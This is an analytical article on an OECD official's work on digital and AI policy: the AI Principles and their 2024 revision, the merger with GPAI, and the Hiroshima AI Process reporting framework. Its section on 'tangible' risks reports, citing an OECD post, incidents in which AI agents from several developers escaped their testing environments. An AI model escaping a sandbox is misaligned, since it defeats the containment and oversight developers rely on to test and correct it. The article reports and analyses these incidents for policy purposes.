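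On the second day, the members, the EU and four other countries adopted a broader text, the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022). They made 15 commitments, including to close digital divides, diversify the supply of semiconductors and address the causes of disinformation. None has a deadline, and it would be hard to show that a government had broken any of the commitments. Ministers gave the OECD more practical instructions, asking it to help countries manage the risks of AI and monitor AI incidents, to measure the value of data, and to review its principles for internet policy.

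The meeting took place two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022), speakers on the AI panel said that existing rules were written for systems with a specific purpose, and that general-purpose AI might need new ones.

The OECD also used the meeting to launch four Recommendations on digital security. Ministers welcomed them but did not adopt them, because adopting Recommendations is the Council's role. One sets out principles for managing security risks in any organisation. The other three advise governments on national strategies, on the security of products and services, and on the treatment of vulnerabilities, which Plonk had worked on at Intel after Spectre. A panel in Gran Canaria urged governments to act quickly on the vulnerabilities Recommendation and companies to look for flaws instead of waiting for attacks. Plonk explained the Recommendations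 in *From raising awareness to changing policies*, an OECD podcast interview about keeping people, businesses and governments secure as they become more connected.

The ministers requested the third result in her biography, the Global Forum on Technology, in their second declaration, and the OECD announced it at the closing session. The forum brings governments, including some outside the OECD, together with companies, trade unions, researchers and campaigners for regular discussion. In its announcement, the OECD suggested quantum computing, semiconductors and synthetic biology as possible subjects, and said the forum should concentrate on technologies that other international bodies had neglected. The forum's discussions may also inform later principles.

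## Deputy Director responsible for digital and AI policy, since 2023

Plonk became a Deputy Director in 2023, according to her official biographies. Her OECD profile says she is responsible for data governance and data flows, AI and emerging technologies, online security and safety, and connectivity. Deputy directors rank below the director (Jerry Sheehan as of September 2025) and above the heads of the divisions that do the research and drafting. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, formerly of Denmark's mission to the United Nations, has led the AI division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. Plonk is therefore further from the drafting than she was as a division head, and her name appears on only a small part of the work she oversees.

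The ITU listing from July 2026 also names her as a member of a Digital Finance task force, but doesn't describe her work there. No later source reports a change of job.

### The AI Principles and their revision

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 were the first AI standard agreed between governments. Under them, those who build and run AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, fairness and privacy, be open about how the systems work, keep them secure and safe, and be accountable for the results. Five further recommendations cover how governments can support this, for example by funding research and preparing workers for job changes.

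In May 2024, ministers adopted a revision of the AI Principles at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. Chatbots and image generators had spread since 2019, and the new text has more on false information, privacy, intellectual property and the environment. Under the revision, there should also be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in unwanted ways. By then, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles.

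The Principles define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned from old loans to predict which new borrowers will default meets this definition, but a spreadsheet that adds up a column of loans does not, because it makes no inferences.

### The case for shared definitions and non-binding rules

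On 20 May 2024, Plonk and three co-authors defended the revision in *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website. The OECD lists the others as Juraj Čorba and Yoichi Iida, government officials from Slovakia and Japan, and Karine Perset of the Secretariat. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are their own and not necessarily the OECD's. The post is therefore better evidence of Plonk's views than a Declaration that ministers negotiated, although readers cannot tell which sentences she wrote.

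Their first argument was that shared definitions let different national laws work together, and they hoped for regulations that "may be different but not conflicting". The EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States had all drawn on the OECD's definitions. A company that sells hiring software in several countries would benefit because it could settle once whether its product counts as AI. But two countries that share a definition can still have conflicting laws. One might require the company to keep every applicant's data for inspectors, while the other requires it to delete the data after a month.

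According to the paper, the Principles avoid the word "ethics" because ethics vary between cultures, so the OECD chose more specific terms such as fairness and transparency. This reasoning is not very convincing for fairness. One person may call a lender fair if it applies the same test to everybody, and another only if it approves similar shares of men and women, so a government still has to choose between the two definitions.

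Second, they argued that non-binding principles suit countries with different cultures and economies because each government can adapt them at its own pace. They called endorsement a "strong commitment" and pointed to the OECD's monitoring of national policies, which can embarrass a government but not compel it to act. Elizabeth Denham's complaint that the 2022 Declaration on access to data was not mandatory also applies to the Principles, since a government can endorse them, do very little, and remain on the list of 47.

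However, they wrote that the Principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI" and that national regulation would be crucial. On this view, the OECD supplies terms and aims that parliaments can choose to turn into law. The definition's spread into European law is good evidence that this can work. It is weaker evidence for their heading on this part of the post, "Non-binding principles work for everyone", because people harmed by a badly designed system get nothing from a principle that their government has not enacted.

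### "Tangible" risks and escaping agents

The third argument has aged worst. It was that the Principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks, misuse and violations of privacy "rather than hypothetical scenarios", and that the OECD would deal with those scenarios in other ways, including horizon scanning, the study of developments that may become important in the next several years.

By December 2026, one such scenario had happened. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by guest authors Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, referred to incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. Developers test agents in closed-off computer systems so that mistakes don't affect anything outside.

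Régis and her co-authors explained why it is risky to wait until a danger is well documented. Officials usually assess a risk by estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be. An engineer designing a flood wall can consult a century of river levels, but AI agents have no such record, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what they will do in use. By the time the data is conclusive, it may be too late to prevent the harm. They recommended that governments reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course, all of which officials can do without predicting a particular accident.

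Plonk and her co-authors could fairly reply that they assigned unlikely or distant scenarios to a different kind of work rather than dismissing them, and that 47 jurisdictions would probably not have endorsed a text full of speculation. The revised Principles also cover an escaped agent fairly well, since they ask for a way to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. But that clause is useful because it applies whether or not a danger is tangible yet. The distinction between tangible and distant dangers is harder to defend, because dangers assigned to horizon scanning are only studied, while governments make commitments on those covered by the Principles. Escaping agents moved from the first group to the second in about two and a half years.

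### The merger with GPAI

In July 2024, the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada, France and other governments had founded in 2020 to support practical projects on responsible AI. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name. Korea and Singapore co-chaired its council in early 2026, and countries outside the OECD, such as India, can be members.

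At a Washington event in January 2026, Plonk said the OECD had linked the AI Principles, GPAI and a reporting scheme for companies "somewhat intentionally, and I hope strategically", according to Brookings' automated transcript, *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that joins GPAI gives its companies access to the reporting scheme, and interest in the scheme may bring more governments to GPAI.

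### How companies report

The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire.

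Twenty organisations from ten countries tried the draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records that they found questions repetitive and instructions and terms unclear, and worried about what would happen to confidential answers.

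The OECD launched the finished framework in February 2025, when 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had pledged to complete it. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
- what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits;
- who is responsible inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents;
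- how it tells people that AI produced something;
- what research it does on safety;
- how it tries to benefit society more widely.

The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them or check that they are true.

### What the first reports showed

Twenty-five organisations reported in the first round. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* Many organisations described adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of the most capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards when a model acquires a dangerous ability. Larger companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and similar technical marks on AI-generated content remained rare outside some large firms.

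Several participants found the exercise useful internally because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading the report.

Outside readers got less from the reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who knew the process. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that their reports covered different things.

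The questions were part of the problem. Many asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a company could answer only that it had a privacy policy. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and they often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some companies under heavy public scrutiny, which had the resources to write more, gave less detail and linked to their own documents, which they can change or delete.

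The OECD had promised "comparable information" at the launch, but its *G7 AI transparency reporting* says participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports and argued that ranking would penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But customers compare suppliers before choosing one, so a framework that makes comparison easy will lead to rankings even if the OECD doesn't publish one.

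### Whether voluntary reporting is enough

A company with poor safety practices can choose not to report. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations that helped design the framework, fewer than half submitted anything. The published reports therefore come from organisations that were willing to disclose their practices, and cannot show how the industry as a whole behaves.

Sheehan defended voluntary reporting in a statement from the OECD (2025), arguing that common reference points can spread good practice and reduce differences between national rules. Plonk made a more modest case in January 2026, telling the Washington audience "I don't know that we're gonna get consensus globally" on governance, though she said she didn't mean to be pessimistic. She thought this made voluntary procedures more important because they could help countries reach at least some common understanding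 of the risks. Later that morning, David Weller of Google accepted her caution and praised the OECD for not giving up.

Plonk is right to prefer the reports if the alternative is a global treaty that nobody will sign. But where governments already have binding rules, it is more useful to compare the reports with those. *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 guest post for the OECD by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, described how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the reporting framework with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Four fifths of the framework's questions concerned matters that the EU rules also cover, and 58 per cent of those matched strongly or partly, or a little under half of all the questions. A company can therefore reuse much of its work for the EU in the voluntary report, which has the advantage that anyone can read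 it.

Pressure could also come from buyers and insurers. Phil Dawson of Armilla AI, which insures companies against failures of AI systems, said at the same event that common reporting requirements were a "huge help", because his firm had struggled to collect such information from customers. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. Plonk said that the OECD's great hope was for governments to build the framework into their own policies instead of inventing new schemes, and that Japan had done "a little bit of that". A company has little to lose by staying silent without such incentives, but if a report could help win a contract, somebody would need to check that it was true.

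### Version 2.0

In January, Plonk counted 25 published reports and 17 more in preparation, though she didn't know when those would arrive. The total was still 25 on 4 May, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American civil society group CAIDP. Some companies may have been waiting for the lighter version that Plonk had said was coming. It was meant for smaller firms and for deployers, which use AI systems without developing large models themselves.

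She also described plans to connect the reports to two OECD resources. One is a catalogue of more than 750 tools for trustworthy AI, so that readers could see which tools companies use. The other is a monitor of AI incidents, which collects press reports of harm and near misses. Connecting the reports to the monitor could matter more, because readers could compare a company's account of its safeguards with news about its products. Plonk called the OECD's attempts to measure such things "imperfect" and said it was "early days".

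The OECD launched version 2.0 in late May 2026, with more than 50 companies pledged to take part. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, links organisations to the catalogue of tools, and includes questions about AI agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 organisations reported between June and September, more than in the whole first round. If all the pledges were for the new version, about 20 are still outstanding. The OECD's next analysis will use reports received by 15 January 2027.

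The new questions have already produced more precise findings. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi reported that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. An agent without access to email cannot send a damaging email, however badly it behaves, so assessing the model alone can miss what matters most. These are still the organisations' own accounts, but a reader can now count how many claim a given practice, which was hard with the first reports.

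Political support is less certain. When the G7 leaders met in France in June, a few weeks after the launch, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Plonk's documented role is as a senior manager and public advocate. Perset and Fialho Esposito wrote the main analysis of the first round, and Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo wrote the first post on the second round. At the January event, Plonk credited "the team" with preparing the new version. No published account shows which of its features, if any, were her idea.

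### India and the adoption of AI

India hosted a large international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The OECD published two similar posts about its plans there, both titled *Turning AI ambition into action*. An OECD listing credits one, dated 18 February, to Plonk, Rendtorff-Smith and Perset. The listing's summary mentions transparency and open-source tools, which matches the shorter post. It is unclear who wrote the longer post, so its remark that questions about the most advanced models "remain critical" should not be attributed to Plonk.

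The post she signed mostly lists events. One session, with Japan's communications ministry, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys, covered the Hiroshima framework, and another covered free software for testing AI. GPAI's ministers also met at the summit. The authors hoped that it would "rebalance the global AI conversation" towards everyday uses in places such as clinics and farms. They mentioned increasingly autonomous agents as part of AI's spread into practical use, not as a danger in themselves. The 2024 post had a similar emphasis on present uses.

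Shatakratu Sahu of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, had warned Plonk's panel in January that appearing at the summit would not be enough. In two years of following Indian AI policy, he had seen no one treat the Hiroshima framework as the obvious voluntary scheme. India preferred to rely on its existing laws and sector regulators, so he advised the OECD to work with the country's AI Safety Institute and its finance and health regulators. His advice complicates Plonk's strategy, because India was already a GPAI member, and membership had evidently not made the framework well known there.

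On 31 March, Plonk joined the British ambassador to the OECD, Andrew Wood, and two senior OECD colleagues, Yasushi Masaki and Stefano Scarpetta, for a half-hour discussion of AI and work. The discussion was about how the OECD can help its members "broaden the adoption of trustworthy AI by firms and workers", according to the OECD (2026) programme, which does not quote the speakers.
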